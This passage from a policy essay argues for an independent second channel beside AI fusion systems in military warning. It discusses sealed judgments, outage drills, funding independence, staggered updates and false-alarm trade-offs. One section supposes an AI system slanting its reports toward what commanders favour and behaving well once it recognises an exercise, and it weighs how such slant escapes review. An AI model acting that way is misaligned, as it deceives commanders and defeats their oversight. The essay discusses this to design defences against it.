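Two channels can also gradually become more alike. To detect this, each can seal its judgment before seeing the other's, as agents can before a debate, and the headquarters can track how often the two agree. If each channel is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they should agree on 68% of them. If agreement rises to 90% while accuracy stays the same, both must be wrong together on 15% of questions instead of 4%.

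Without sealed judgments, agreement is hard to interpret. EDPS (2025) cites an audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The system may have been very good, or the officers may have stopped questioning it. Recording the officers' own assessments first would have helped distinguish these explanations. Even so, it remains hard to define when oversight is effective, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes.

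The most direct test is to run an exercise with the main fusion system switched off. If the second channel can't produce an assessment because it needs the main system's map, search tool or login, it isn't separate. The EDPS checklist recommends periodically testing operators without the automated system, and experts quoted in *Military must train to fight when communications break down* (Losey, 2023) urged US forces to train for failed communications.

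These rehearsals are becoming more important as older systems disappear. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Defense One, 2026) reports that Maven, which all US combatant commands use, has replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis systems. In October, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Marines are also exploring networks that keep AI tools running when the cloud fails (Tucker, 2026, *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running*). Those networks would help during an outage, but not if the AI tool itself were wrong.

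### Who controls the second channel

A second channel can pass every test and still be cut from the next budget. Preckshot considers management the strongest influence on human diversity because it controls resources and culture. If the office that runs the fusion system also pays for the second channel, it can reduce the channel to a formality. The channel needs its own money and a share of collection, such as satellite time, that the main system's managers can't take away. It also needs the freedom to choose some of its own questions.

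Formal independence offers limited protection. According to Legis1, in May 2025 the US defence secretary ordered the Pentagon's independent testing office to cut staff and drop functions that the law didn't require. The changes affected oversight of 173 weapon programmes.

Separation can also go too far. Hart and Goldwater found that four Air Force commands shared responsibility for missile warning, and thought this was bad for management. They wanted one commander to control most of the resources, but still wanted the people who judge whether an attack is under way to be separate from those who respond to it.

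The second channel also needs the right to send its dissent to the commander without the fusion office's approval. Directive 203 already requires analysts to report significant differences. The EDPS checklist adds a formal way to escalate disagreements between people and a system, and authority for operators to halt it without reprisal. These rights don't guarantee that anyone will listen to the dissent, and in 2023 the Israeli devil's advocate was not heeded.

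A software update can easily carry the same fault into both channels at once. Hayes describes boards that strictly control changes to the US missile-warning system. Central control prevents careless changes, but if one board approves the same update for both channels on the same day, any fault in it reaches both. A headquarters could update one channel first and compare the two for a few weeks before updating the other, though urgent security fixes might not be able to wait that long. The EDPS checklist also calls for reviewing human oversight after each update, because earlier training may no longer apply.

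Finally, the main system shouldn't rank or summarise the second channel's reports. Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models check other models' work on 19 compliance tasks. The checkers caught almost all the errors, but some rejected correct work more often when it came with a more detailed account of the steps taken. A fusion system might similarly mark down a well-documented dissent. The experiment didn't involve intelligence reports, but a simpler reason for caution is that the main system can rank the second channel's reports too low for the commander to notice. The commander should receive them by a separate route, as Strategic Air Command received its direct sensor data.

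### When the main system slants the picture

The faulty chip was fairly easy to catch because its numbers didn't look like a real attack and differed between command posts. An intruder who tampered with a fusion system would probably make the false picture plausible and send everyone the same one. Of the clues that exposed the chip, only the conflict with the direct sensor data would remain.

An AI system might also slant its reports because its training gave it aims its users didn't intend. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback favours work that looks correct to reviewers, so the remaining errors tend to be ones reviewers miss. A fusion system trained on commanders' ratings could learn to favour the explanations they like. In the border case, it might rank evidence for an exercise slightly above evidence for an attack every night, citing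 a genuine source each time. Reading its reports more carefully might not reveal the slant. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly concludes that people can't reliably catch AI agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone.

Planted errors are a weaker test here because a system with its own aims might recognise an exercise and behave well until it ends. Comparing sealed judgments during normal work is harder to evade. The second channel should also use a different base model from the main system, because a shared one might carry the same tampering or aims. The main system should not be able to edit the second channel's data or the test records. Preckshot's guide has a similar rule for reactors, which allows only one-way communication between separated systems. These precautions would make a slant easier to find, but they are unproven against an AI system that is trying to hide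 one.

### Money, false alarms and delay

Separation is expensive. In 1985 GAO told Congress that fixing a 46-cent chip, along with problems in test procedures and facilities, had cost more than $16 million. ORNL found that other industries often use less diversity than nuclear plants, partly because of size, weight, power and cost. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, sensibly recommends more diversity as uncertainty or the consequences of failure grow. A headquarters could therefore reserve a full second channel for a few questions, such as whether an attack is coming, and rely on random audits for the rest.

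With a second channel, the commander must also choose between more false alarms and more unanswered attacks. In the earlier example, each channel misses 10% of attacks and both miss 2.6%. If the commander acts when either channel warns, only 2.6% of attacks go unanswered. But if each channel also raises false alarms independently in 5% of quiet periods, the commander will get a false alarm in almost 10% of quiet periods. If the commander waits for both channels to agree, false alarms become rare, but about 17% of attacks go unanswered.

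One solution is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. A warning from one channel could justify steps that are easy to reverse, such as moving a reserve closer to the border, while an irreversible step would require warnings from both channels. Hart and Goldwater similarly defended the decision to start the bombers' engines by pointing out that the crews could shut them down again.

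The time available limits how much can be checked. Hayes explains that US forces accept more false warnings of short-range missiles, because troops have little time to take cover, but demand far greater accuracy in warnings of a nuclear attack on the United States. In a fast crisis, a second channel is useful only if its assessment is already displayed.
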